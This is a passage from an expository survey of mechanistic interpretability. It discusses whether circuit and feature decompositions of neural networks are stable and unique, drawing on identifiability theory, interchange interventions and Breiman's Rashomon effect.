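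The study did this once with attention heads and feedforward blocks as the parts, and again with individual neurons. It also removed each task's circuit and compared the damage to that task with the damage from removing the circuits of the other five. The results for EAP-IG were:

| Parts | Share of an input's circuit covered by the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost when the removed circuit is the task's own |
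|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 4% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were very consistent from one input to the next, but removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. Most of the recurring components were ones the model needs for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were feedforward blocks. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from input to input. Circuits built from SAE features gave similar results to the neuron circuits in a smaller test on one model.

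Addition was an exception. When the study removed only the heads and blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, addition lost 95 percent of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost an average of 25 percent. So heads and blocks can sometimes isolate a task, though they usually didn't in this study.

Switching methods changed the circuit more than switching tasks did. Circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Repeated searches with an overlap of 0.56 would therefore agree no more than these circuits for unrelated behaviours do, even though 0.56 would compare well with a random baseline.

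### Different circuits, similar performance

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also behave differently. In their main task, which is copying, the model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

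They found the circuits with ACDC, which starts with the whole network and tests its edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's activation with one from an altered input and permanently removes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. Whether an edge is removed depends on which others are already gone. If two edges can do the same job, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

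Makou and colleagues searched for circuits using words from four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each, sampling new words each time. In the smallest model, about 70 percent of edges appeared in all three searches for a given range. In the largest, only 21 to 27 percent did.

The average Jaccard overlap between searches in the same range fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Chance explains a little of this drop, because random circuits of the same size would have an overlap of about 0.18 in the smallest model, where circuits contain nearly a third of all edges, and about 0.01 in the largest, where they contain about 3 percent.

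The different circuits nonetheless performed almost equally well. When Makou and colleagues tested circuits on words from another search in the same frequency range, the circuits averaged 99 to 102 percent of their accuracy on words from their own search, depending on the model. Edges found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In the largest model, adding these edges to the ones common to all ranges raised accuracy on other ranges by 97 percent as much as on the range where they were found.

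Keeping only the edges found under all five conditions preserved just 14 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Keeping the edges found under at least three conditions preserved nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. This would be expected if the network has several routes for the same information and each search keeps only some of them. In that case, the edges common to all the circuits would leave out steps that every circuit performs, because different circuits perform them by different routes.

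Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, because two circuits can have similar accuracy but work differently. In all but the smallest model, the prediction followed the swapped activation at least 94 percent of the time, which suggests that these models represent the answer in much the same form for both kinds of prompt. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed that the rules depended on different components. They found that the resulting circuits differed in both structure and performance.

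The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if any of its edges belongs to the circuit. When Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy in the largest model was 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the edges that ACDC had selected. Under the looser test, a circuit that is missing essential edges can appear to work.

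## Can one network have several correct decompositions?

When two analyses of the same fixed network disagree, one may be wrong, and more data or a better method would show which. But both may also meet every standard the analysts set. In that case, repeating the work more carefully won't resolve the disagreement, because the standards allow more than one answer.

### What identifiability means

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could come from only one setting of its parameters. If P_θ is the distribution of data that the parameters θ produce, this means

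P_θ = P_θ′ only if θ = θ′, up to renaming

The same idea applies to explanations of a network. An analyst fixes the behaviour to explain and a standard for success, such as reproducing every output. The explanation is identifiable if all candidates that meet the standard are the same except for the names of their parts.

Identifiability is different from stability. A search with no random steps returns the same circuit every time, even if thousands of others would have passed the same test. A random search can be unstable even when only one answer is correct, if it often misses that answer. More data reduces sampling noise, but even unlimited data doesn't fix a failure of identifiability.

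Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. An observer watches an agent but can't see which of two actions it takes. From a certain state, outcome 1 follows half the time and outcome 2 the other half. Two accounts fit equally well:

| | Chance that action 1 gives outcome 1 | Chance that action 2 gives outcome 1 | How often the agent takes each |
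|---|---|---|---|
| Certain actions | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Uncertain actions | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The first predicts outcome 1 with probability ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½, and the second with probability ½ · ¾ + ½ · ¼ = ½. Renaming the actions can turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), but not into (¾, ¼). Any pair (q, 1 − q) gives the same prediction, so infinitely many accounts fit. The two accounts also differ in substance, because the agent controls the outcome in the first and only shifts the odds in the second. Vereecken and colleagues similarly found that many sets of options fitted their demonstrations equally well.

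### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the explanations of a large network that would pass a test, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search completely. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A person might split XOR into two subtasks, checking that at least one input is 1 and checking that the inputs are not both 1, and then require both conditions to hold.

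They tested the two strategies that researchers commonly use. The first finds a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues listed the possible circuits, ran each as if the rest of the network didn't exist, and calculated

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the network agree

A circuit was called perfect if its error was zero. Interpreting such a circuit meant choosing a cut-off for each neuron, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looking for a logic gate that computes the neuron's values from those of earlier neurons. An interpretation passed if a gate was found for every neuron in the circuit.

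The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for the neurons that hold its intermediate values. For example, in the algorithm "at least one, and not both", the value of "not both" is 0 for the base inputs (1, 1) and 1 for the source inputs (1, 0). Inserting the source's value into the base run should therefore change the algorithm's answer from 0 to 1. The analyst then copies the activations of the neurons said to hold "not both" from the network's source run into its base run. Two binary inputs give 16 pairs of base and source, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's after these interventions.

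Méloux and colleagues report full results for two XOR networks of this size:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms with a perfect score | 2 | 4 |
| Sets of locations for those algorithms | 159 | 12 |

### Where do so many answers come from?

Some of them reflect a real ambiguity about what a neuron does. In one circuit of the second network, a later neuron is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when exactly one is 1. With a cut-off of 0.777, it computes "not both", which is a step towards XOR. With a cut-off of 0.987, it already computes XOR, and the last layer only copies the result. Both readings pass, but they place the XOR computation in different layers.

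Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. With the lower cut-off, the same neuron can be interpreted either as an OR of two earlier neurons or as a copy of the first. These gates give different outputs only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1. If the two earlier neurons compute "not both" and "neither" respectively, no input produces that case.

The four algorithms that fit the second network also differ less than they seem to. Two of them are the same formula with zeros and ones swapped at the intermediate steps, and they use the same neurons. The other two form a similar pair that computes XOR in the same way, then adds a redundant check that at least one input is 1. If swapping the values only relabels an algorithm, the network has one basic algorithm and a version with the extra check. The ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because two different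 neurons in the first hidden layer each qualify as the place where the network computes whether at least one input is 1.

So the enormous totals exaggerate the number of rival explanations, though the standards do accept several that conflict. Stricter training slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but didn't remove the problem. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400.

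### Do the counts carry over to large models?

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to rule out an explanation. A language model can be tested on an endless variety of prompts, but a larger network also has many more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues found evidence for both effects. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are lower bounds because the circuit search had to skip the densest circuits. Training one network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per network, up to about four gates.

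They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But those layers again had only three neurons each, so this is mainly evidence that the problem persists with more realistic data, not that it persists in wide layers.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In pretrained language models from three families, it tested every subset of the neurons that a typical study would report as the explanation of a model's answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The results also depended on how the neurons were disabled. Setting their activations to zero and replacing them with activations from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons.

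For larger circuits, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes a formal test. A model shows strong non-uniqueness on a task if two circuits both nearly match its accuracy but have a Jaccard overlap close to zero. However, two such circuits aren't necessarily competing explanations. Makou and colleagues cite research on Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways write the answer at the same time. Two of these pathways might each reproduce the behaviour alone, and together they would meet the test's criteria. A complete description would include both, and there might be only one such description.

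This suggests that a circuit should meet a stricter test than sufficiency. Méloux and colleagues recommend that an explanation also show that the absence of the components it leaves out makes no causal difference. Choosing the sparsest circuit is a weaker remedy, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation, and sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

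### When any algorithm fits any network

An interchange intervention tests whether the network responds correctly to changes in its activations. How demanding this test is depends on where the analyst may look for the algorithm's values. In larger networks a value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function that gives the activations new coordinates. They copy some of the new coordinates from the source run into the base run, then convert the result back with φ⁻¹. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's, and normally restricts φ to rotations.

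Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some φ gives a perfect score, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
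- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third conditions. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough φ can map those activations to whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires for that input. After the exchange, φ⁻¹ can return activations that lead to the required answer. The map then works like a lookup table, and the score reflects the map more than the network.

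Sutter and colleagues showed that trained maps can do something similar in practice. They used Pythia language models on the name-prediction task. Their algorithm has a single intermediate value, which records which of the two people comes first in the second part of the sentence. Non-linear maps scored 100 percent even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

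Restricting φ also changed where a computation seemed to happen. A small network had to judge whether two pairs of inputs matched, meaning that the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but much less reliably in the third, while non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer.

One safeguard is to test the map on new material. Maps that had looked perfect scored poorly when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do so when they repeat sequences. It also notes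 that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

### A linear map can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the neuroscientists' worry applies to language models. A linear map can connect a direction that separates the inputs to one that changes the output, even if the two are unrelated in the network's normal operation.

Suppose x is +1 when an addition problem involves carrying a one and −1 when it doesn't, and the rest of the network ignores x. Suppose also that y is normally 0, but that pushing it to +4 adds 10 to the answer and pushing it to −4 subtracts 10. An analyst chooses the coordinates

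u = x and v = y − 2x

and exchanges u while keeping v fixed. Converting back gives

new y = 2 (x in the source − x in the base)

If the base has a carry and the source doesn't, y becomes −4 and the answer falls by 10. The reverse exchange raises the answer by 10, and the exchange changes nothing if both problems have a carry or neither does. This is how a carry variable should behave, but the network never used x.

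Sutter and colleagues found such a case in Llama 3.1 8B. In the sum 27 + 64 = 91, replacing the carry with the one from 18 + 11 should give 81. Rotations couldn't find a carry variable that behaved this way, but a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map of just two dimensions could. When they deleted those two dimensions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on the two dimensions they found, but not proof, because models can compensate for deleted parts.

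They also made Pythia-1b appear to choose between "is" and "are" by whether the subject was a man or a woman. Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, since no competent English speaker uses it. The carry is more worrying because it is plausible, and an established interpretability benchmark had included it as a step.

An earlier dispute concerned a narrower version of the problem, in which the separating direction has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using such a direction isn't inherently wrong, because a network's real representation of something may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues accept that a network can legitimately use complicated representations, but object that almost any pair of directions passes the test if it meets some mild conditions, whether or not the two are related. This fault differs from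 non-identifiability, since even a unique alignment could be spurious, but spurious alignments do add to the number that pass. Deletion tests like those of Lepori and colleagues usefully complement this test by checking whether the network needs a part, as well as whether the part can control the output.

### When the whole is unique but its pieces aren't

Sometimes several decompositions are acceptable because they differ only in how they describe the inside of one part. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) identify when such differences are harmless in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They divide the coordinates of a representation into blocks, with one high-level concept for each, and consider interventions that set a whole block at once. Any invertible change of coordinates within a block preserves the meaning of every such intervention, as long as the analyst updates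 the translation between blocks and concepts. Moving coordinates to new positions also preserves it, if the analyst keeps track of where each block went. Any other change fails to preserve it for at least one possible set of concepts.

A change of variables can make a simple intervention more complicated. If an analyst starts with two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, and replaces them with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂, then setting x₁ to 0 requires copying y₂ into y₁ instead of setting one variable to a fixed value. Recovering x₁ also requires both y₁ and y₂.

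In the synthetic SAE experiment described earlier, different runs split the same plane into different features. The plane as a whole could therefore have a stable causal meaning even if no single feature in it did. An analyst could then make claims about interventions on the plane but not about its individual directions.

### Conditions for a unique answer

Several recent theorems give conditions under which an analyst can recover the parts of a task uniquely. Most rely on some form of variation that separates the parts.

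For Schur's unseen actions, the variation comes from watching several agents with different habits. If e is the agent, o the current state and o′ the next one, then

p(o′ | o, e) = Σ p(o′ | o, a) · π_e(a | o)

where the sum runs over the actions a, and π_e(a | o) is how often agent e takes each. Schur assumes that the agent's identity affects the outcome only through its action, that the analyst knows the number of actions, and that no action's effect is a combination of the others'. There must be at least as many agents as actions, and their habits must differ widely. Among all the accounts that fit, the analyst chooses the one in which the actions' effects are least spread out. Under these conditions it is the true one, up to renaming.

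With only two actions, the requirement on habits is severe because, in each state, one agent must always take the first action and another must always take the second. Suppose outcome 1 follows three quarters of the time for one agent and one quarter for the other. The method's estimates would be that the actions lead to outcome 1 with chances of ¾ and ¼, and that each agent always takes one of them. If each action in fact always leads to the same outcome and both agents mix the actions, these estimates are wrong, and the error can't be detected from the data. With three or more actions, the condition no longer requires every action to have an agent that always takes it.

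Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, ask a more basic question, namely what kind of thing a subgoal is. They compare three ways in which a hidden variable d could link an agent's state s to its action a:

- As a common cause, d influences both, as the weather might.
- As an intermediate step, s influences d, which influences a.
- As a selection, s and a together determine whether the agent achieves d, and the recordings include only the combinations that did.

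They argue that subgoals are selections. Holding d fixed distinguishes the three cases, because s and a become independent in the first two but remain dependent in the third. This test assumes that d plays only one of the three roles, that the role stays the same over time, and that no independence in the data is a coincidence. If a subgoal is a selection, it should also give no further information about the next state once the state and action are known, because the next state depends on what the agent does, regardless of what it is trying to achieve.

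These results can establish that subgoals exist, but they don't show where each subtask begins and ends. To locate these boundaries, Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of options that could have produced the recordings, with separate options wherever the same state leads to different choices. For example, a driver who sometimes turns left at a crossroads and sometimes right needs two options. Several sets can still tie for smallest, because it may not matter how far before the crossroads each option starts.

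### Recovering the steps of written reasoning

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, prove a more ambitious result about the worked solutions that language models write. In their account, a problem leads to a hierarchy of hidden choices, which in turn produce the text. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting one expression into another. Others select a route, such as which earlier result to use next. The theorem says that the text determines these choices and their connections, up to renaming, if certain conditions hold. In plain words, the main ones are:

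- Every choice has a cue in the text that depends on it alone and can take more values than the choice has options.
- Different options leave different traces. After 2(x + 3) = 14, the line x + 3 = 7 shows that the writer divided first, and 2x + 6 = 14 shows that the writer expanded first.
- Only some combinations of steps occur.
- No independence or simplicity in the data is a coincidence.
- Each hidden choice is the coarsest summary that keeps all the relevant information, and no two choices have exactly the same connections.

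The proof works by finding bottlenecks. Suppose a cue has ten possible values but is connected to the rest of the text only through a choice with three options. A table of how often each value occurs with each version of the rest of the text is then a mixture of three tables, one for each option, in which the cue and the rest of the text are independent. A ten-valued cue could have required ten such tables, so finding that three are enough reveals the hidden choice. Repeating this from the bottom up recovers the hierarchy.

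Kong and colleagues use the theorem to explain why example solutions alone may not be enough. If every problem comes with one standard solution, the same skills and routes always appear together, so one can't tell from the text which produced what. Reinforcement learning makes the model try other solutions and rewards those that work. This can separate the modules if the model sometimes reaches the informative variations and they succeed more often than the alternatives. In string-manipulation experiments, models trained this way recombined familiar steps in new orders.

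The theorem concerns the process that generates the text, not the network's weights. By this account, two networks that wrote exactly the same solutions would have the same modules, even if they used entirely different circuits. The theorem also proves uniqueness only among descriptions that meet its conditions, and some of those conditions, such as preferring the coarsest summary, exclude alternative descriptions by definition.

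### Which assumptions can an analyst check?

| Assumption | Check in a trained network |
|---|---|
| No two inputs give the same activations | Run many inputs and look for matches |
| Each action has its own effect | Try every action from the same simulated state |
| The agents' habits differ enough | Read the action probabilities from each agent's policy |
| Subgoals don't change how the world responds | Inspect the simulator's rules |
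| Every choice has its own cue in the text | Possible only after finding candidate choices |
| No independence is a coincidence | Not possible without knowing the true structure |
| The coarsest description is the right one | None, because this is a convention |

The checks on actions work for simulated agents because their designers know which actions are available. They don't directly help with hidden options, because the analyst is still trying to find the number and boundaries of those options.

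With a trained network, unlike with recorded behaviour alone, an analyst can force activations into combinations that no input produces. This can distinguish the XOR neuron that computes an OR from one that copies its first input. But the result describes how the network would respond in a state it never enters, which may not be part of what the analyst set out to explain.

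## When does instability count against an explanation?

Whether instability undermines an explanation depends on what the explanation is about. A decomposition that changes from run to run may still be accurate, because two trained networks may work differently, and a single network may have more than one accurate description.

### The argument from instability

The case against an unstable decomposition has four steps:

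1. An explanation has a target, the thing it explains, and the target should determine what the explanation contains.
2. A researcher repeats the work and gets a different decomposition.
3. The target was the same both times.
4. Therefore something other than the target, such as a seed, determined part of the decomposition.

If a decomposition changes when only the seed changes, it depends on the seed as well as the target. An analyst who reads the whole decomposition as information about the target will then mistake some effects of the seed for properties of the target.

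This conclusion applies only to the part of D that changes. About half the features in the GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared almost every time, and the argument gives no reason to doubt those. It also doesn't show that the changing part is false, because a seed might only select which of several accurate descriptions a method returns. In that case, the mistake would be to assume that whatever one description leaves out doesn't exist, like concluding from a photograph of the front of a house that it has no back door.

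The argument most often goes wrong at step 3. Retraining keeps the architecture, the data and the training procedure but produces a different network. The target of the explanation stays the same if it is how such networks generally solve the task, but changes if it is one particular network, in which case a different decomposition is no surprise. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) borrows the philosopher Windelband's 1894 distinction between nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, and idiographic research, which studies individual cases. A field can do both, but retraining tests only claims about general laws.

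### Three claims and two kinds of repetition

The table applies the argument to three claims someone might make about the odd-one-out network.

| Claim | The decomposition changes after retraining | The decomposition changes after a second analysis of the same network |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of this kind detect "inside" and "in contact" separately | Counts against the claim, if the method gives consistent results on each network | Weakens the evidence, because differences between networks may come from the method |
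| These weights are this network's own parts | Irrelevant, because retraining produces another network | Counts against the claim that these are *the* parts, though they may still belong to one accurate description |
| Deleting these weights will damage "inside" and spare "in contact" | Irrelevant to this network, though the next one needs its own test | Doesn't settle the matter, because the deletion test does |

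A general claim rarely fails outright. If eight of ten retrained networks have two detectors and two have templates, "networks do this" becomes "most networks do this", which may still be worth knowing. Complete agreement in a small sample also leaves room for exceptions. If n independently trained networks all show the same split, the share of exceptions could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

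1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 63 percent for three networks, 26 percent for ten and 6 percent for fifty. Many of the studies described so far used three to ten networks.

Bali and colleagues give an example in which the explanation is meant to describe something outside the network. A circuit found in a model trained on disease data might look like a discovery about the disease. They argue that nobody should treat it as a definitive account unless it recurs across several random initialisations. Recurrence is necessary but not sufficient, since every network could learn the same misleading shortcut from the same data.

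For a claim about one network's own parts, only repeated searches of that same network matter. If one search places the "inside" weights in early layers and another places them in late layers, the analyst can no longer say that the "inside" module is in the early layers. The early weights may still be enough to judge "inside", but a test would have to confirm this.

Claims about an intervention's effects don't depend on where the idea for the intervention came from. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a piece of one weight matrix that was active on the opening characters of emoticons, such as a colon, but not on the same characters elsewhere. The researchers rewrote the piece's output direction so that the model would predict the letter "o" next, making a surprised face. They then measured how much the edit changed the model's predictions on the 20 tokens either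 side of the emoticon and on all other text where the piece shouldn't matter.

Those measurements show how well the edit worked, whether or not another seed would have produced the same piece. They don't show that the piece is the model's emoticon mechanism, and at least five other pieces were active on the same characters. The researchers also say they picked a favourable case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the edit on both measures. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

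An unstable search can still bias this kind of claim. If an analyst runs twenty searches and keeps the part whose deletion looks most selective, they will, on average, overestimate its selectivity. They can avoid this by testing the chosen part on examples that weren't used to choose it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

The first step of the argument assumes that the target allows only one explanation. Researchers disagree about whether this requirement is reasonable.

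Méloux and colleagues trace the expectation of a single explanation partly to psychology. People prefer accounts that fit scattered observations into one story, and several incompatible accounts leave them feeling that they haven't understood. This preference isn't evidence that a single explanation exists. A better reason to want one is that understanding a network includes knowing what would happen if some part of it were different. Someone who accepts two explanations that predict different outcomes doesn't know what would happen.

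Some safety proposals rest on an even stronger assumption, that a model has a definite list of features. Paulo and Belrose point out that researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and then check a property such as "a model will never lie". Their results led them to give up the assumption of a definite list, at least for SAEs. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", one of many ways to divide activations into categories that could be divided further.

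This position is attractive because it preserves the value of individual results. For example, the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations was informative even though another run missed it. But the position also limits a common inference. If one dictionary contains no feature for deception, that is weak evidence that the model has none, because every dictionary misses many features that others find. Anyone who defends a decomposition as useful must also name the use and show that the decomposition serves it better than the alternatives, as the comparison with fine-tuning did for the emoticon edit.

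*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* goes further and suggests that there may be "an entire space" of equally good decompositions, all faithful to the network. Agreement between seeds would then be desirable, but less important than faithfulness. The paper illustrates the point with an undesirable decomposition that has a separate component for each training input. Each component produces exactly the network's output on its input, and all the other components are declared unimportant there. An analyst could build this decomposition without looking inside the network. If they used a fixed rule, the components would be the same every time, yet contain no information about how the network works.

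The method in that work excludes such lookup tables by requiring that the unimportant components be removable in any combination, not just all at once. This helps explain why the work ranks faithfulness above agreement. If components can be removed this way, an analyst could explain the network on one input, then on another, and combine the two explanations without either invalidating the other.

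It is plausible that one trained network has many faithful decompositions, but the evidence is thin. The researchers reason that networks learn so well because many different solutions are available to them. That concerns training, where many settings of the weights can do the task, so it doesn't show that one finished network has many faithful decompositions. The researchers' own decompositions also may not be faithful enough to support the idea. When they searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would do the most damage, the KL divergence between the model's new and original predictions reached 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They don't think complete resistance to such a search is necessary, or even desirable, because an adversary can exploit random interference that would never matter in practice. Still, two decompositions that both fail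 this test might disagree because each is partly wrong.

A more general case against uniqueness comes from philosophy of science. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", which it finds in phrases such as "carving neural networks at their joints". It favours explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several cross-cutting models, each suited to a different aim. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the best explanation depends partly on a person's existing concepts and goals. Someone making a crude change to a model's behaviour needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its performance.

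Pluralism works well for some of the disagreements described earlier. An account of modular addition in terms of approximate cosets and one in terms of individual frequencies can both be right, because the first is for comparing networks and the second is for predicting what happens when someone deletes a group of neurons. But pluralism doesn't cover the central case, in which two SAEs differ only in their seeds. They have the same purpose, data and level of detail, so a difference in aims can't explain why they disagree. In their experiments, Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the way of simplifying fixed, and counted two explanations as incompatible only if they still differed in the algorithm or in its location in the network.

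They also mention a possible precedent for accepting such conflicts. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which describe a moving system in terms of different quantities but predict the same motion. For ordinary systems, physicists can translate between the two, which makes it easier to use both, but no such translation is usually available for two dictionaries from different seeds.

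### Harmless and conflicting differences

A good way to test whether a difference between two decompositions of the same network matters is to try restating every intervention on the parts of one as an intervention on the parts of the other. The difference is harmless if this is possible and both decompositions predict the same result for each intervention. If they predict different results for the same intervention, they conflict.

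**Renaming.** If feature 12 in one dictionary is feature 40 in another, removing either has the same effect.

**Rotation.** Suppose one dictionary has two perpendicular features, a and b, and another has two features in the same plane, turned by 45 degrees:

c = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2

An activation with strengths 3 on a and 1 on b has strengths 2.83 on c and 1.41 on d. If both analysts claim only that the plane carries information about grammatical number, they agree, and both predict that deleting the plane will remove that information.

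Now suppose that the first analyst says a alone represents "plural", and the second says c alone does. Deleting a changes the strengths on c and d to 0.71 and −0.71. The first analyst predicts that the plural signal will be gone, and the second predicts that a quarter of it will remain. The same rotation is harmless for a claim about the plane and a conflict for claims about single directions. (The negative strength is a further obstacle, because features in a standard SAE can't have one. The second dictionary has no way to express the activation that is left.)

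One dictionary might have a single feature for punctuation where a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. If the finer features add up to the coarse one, deleting all of them should have the same effect as deleting the coarse one. Such splits seem to be common. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compared two sets of transcoders, one with eight times as many features as the other, and found that 57 percent of features in the smaller set had more than one close match in the larger. The figure for its own parameter decomposition was 2.7 percent across the same eightfold range.

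However, a finer decomposition can mislead. Paulo and Belrose cite work on dictionaries that contain both a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", and a specific one, such as the word "lion". The specific feature can prevent the general one from being active on "lion", an exception that the general feature's label doesn't show. When this happens, an analyst who trusts the label will wrongly predict that removing the general feature affects how the model spells "lion".

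**A conflict.** Return to the two searches that placed "inside" in different layers. One analyst says the network judges "inside" in the early weights only, and the other says it does so in the late weights only. Deleting each set separately, and then both together, distinguishes these claims from each other and from two further possibilities:

| Deleted weights | Early only | Late only | Two parallel routes | One route through both |
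|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | "Inside" fails | "Inside" survives | "Inside" survives | "Inside" fails |
| Late | "Inside" survives | "Inside" fails | "Inside" survives | "Inside" fails |
| Both | "Inside" fails | "Inside" fails | "Inside" fails | "Inside" fails |

In the last two columns, each analyst found a real part of the network, and their only mistake was calling it the whole explanation. Disagreement between searches would be useful in these cases because it would point to parts that either search alone would miss. Real results are less clear-cut because deleting a part usually causes partial damage, and some networks compensate for missing parts.

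The test requires both analysts to commit themselves. "This region is involved in judging shapes" conflicts with almost nothing, because it hardly predicts anything.

### The Rashomon effect

Statisticians met a similar problem well before researchers began studying the internals of language models. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories.

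Breiman's main example is a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others. With 30 possible variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them. An analyst usually reports the equation with the smallest error, but many others typically come within 1 percent of it. For illustration, Breiman writes out three such equations, each giving a different account of which variables matter. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

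Breiman found the same thing with other kinds of model. Removing a random 2 to 3 percent of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with nearly the same error. In an early experiment on training seeds, he also trained a small neural network on simple data 100 times, each time from random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. He linked the effect to instability, which he thought arises when many good models are crowded together, so that a slight change in the data or the procedure causes a jump from one to another.

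Breiman tells a story to show how easy decision trees are to interpret, but it also illustrates the danger of interpreting an unstable one. He had built a tree to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to a group of judges. One branch separated out a district with longer delays. As he left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Yet by his own account, a slightly different set of cases could have produced a tree with other branches, and perhaps no judge would have mentioned District N.

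Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, is more optimistic. Computers can now list all the good models of certain kinds, such as small decision trees, rather than finding only a few. Rudin also argues that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones, so if all the functions close to a complicated model are also accurate, one of them is probably simpler. Rudin intends the argument for noisy problems, such as predicting crime or equipment failure, and notes that the effect may be weaker where the right answer is nearly certain, as in recognising a chair in a photograph.

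Retraining a neural network samples from a large set of good networks, and repeating an analysis may similarly sample from a large set of good decompositions. But the two cases differ in two important ways.

Two conflicting decompositions of a network often predict different results for an experiment that researchers could run the same day, since they have the whole network on a computer and can delete any part of it, as often as they need to. A statistician who studies court delays has a fixed set of cases and can't rerun the courts with one district removed, so there may never be a way to choose between two regressions that fit those cases equally well.

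Rudin's solution also doesn't transfer easily to language models. If a short decision tree predicts equipment failures as well as a complicated model, engineers can use the tree instead, and its rules explain its predictions because they produce them. A simple decomposition of a language model doesn't replace the model, which people go on using. Simplicity makes the decomposition easier to work with but doesn't guarantee that the network works that way.

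### Multiple realisability

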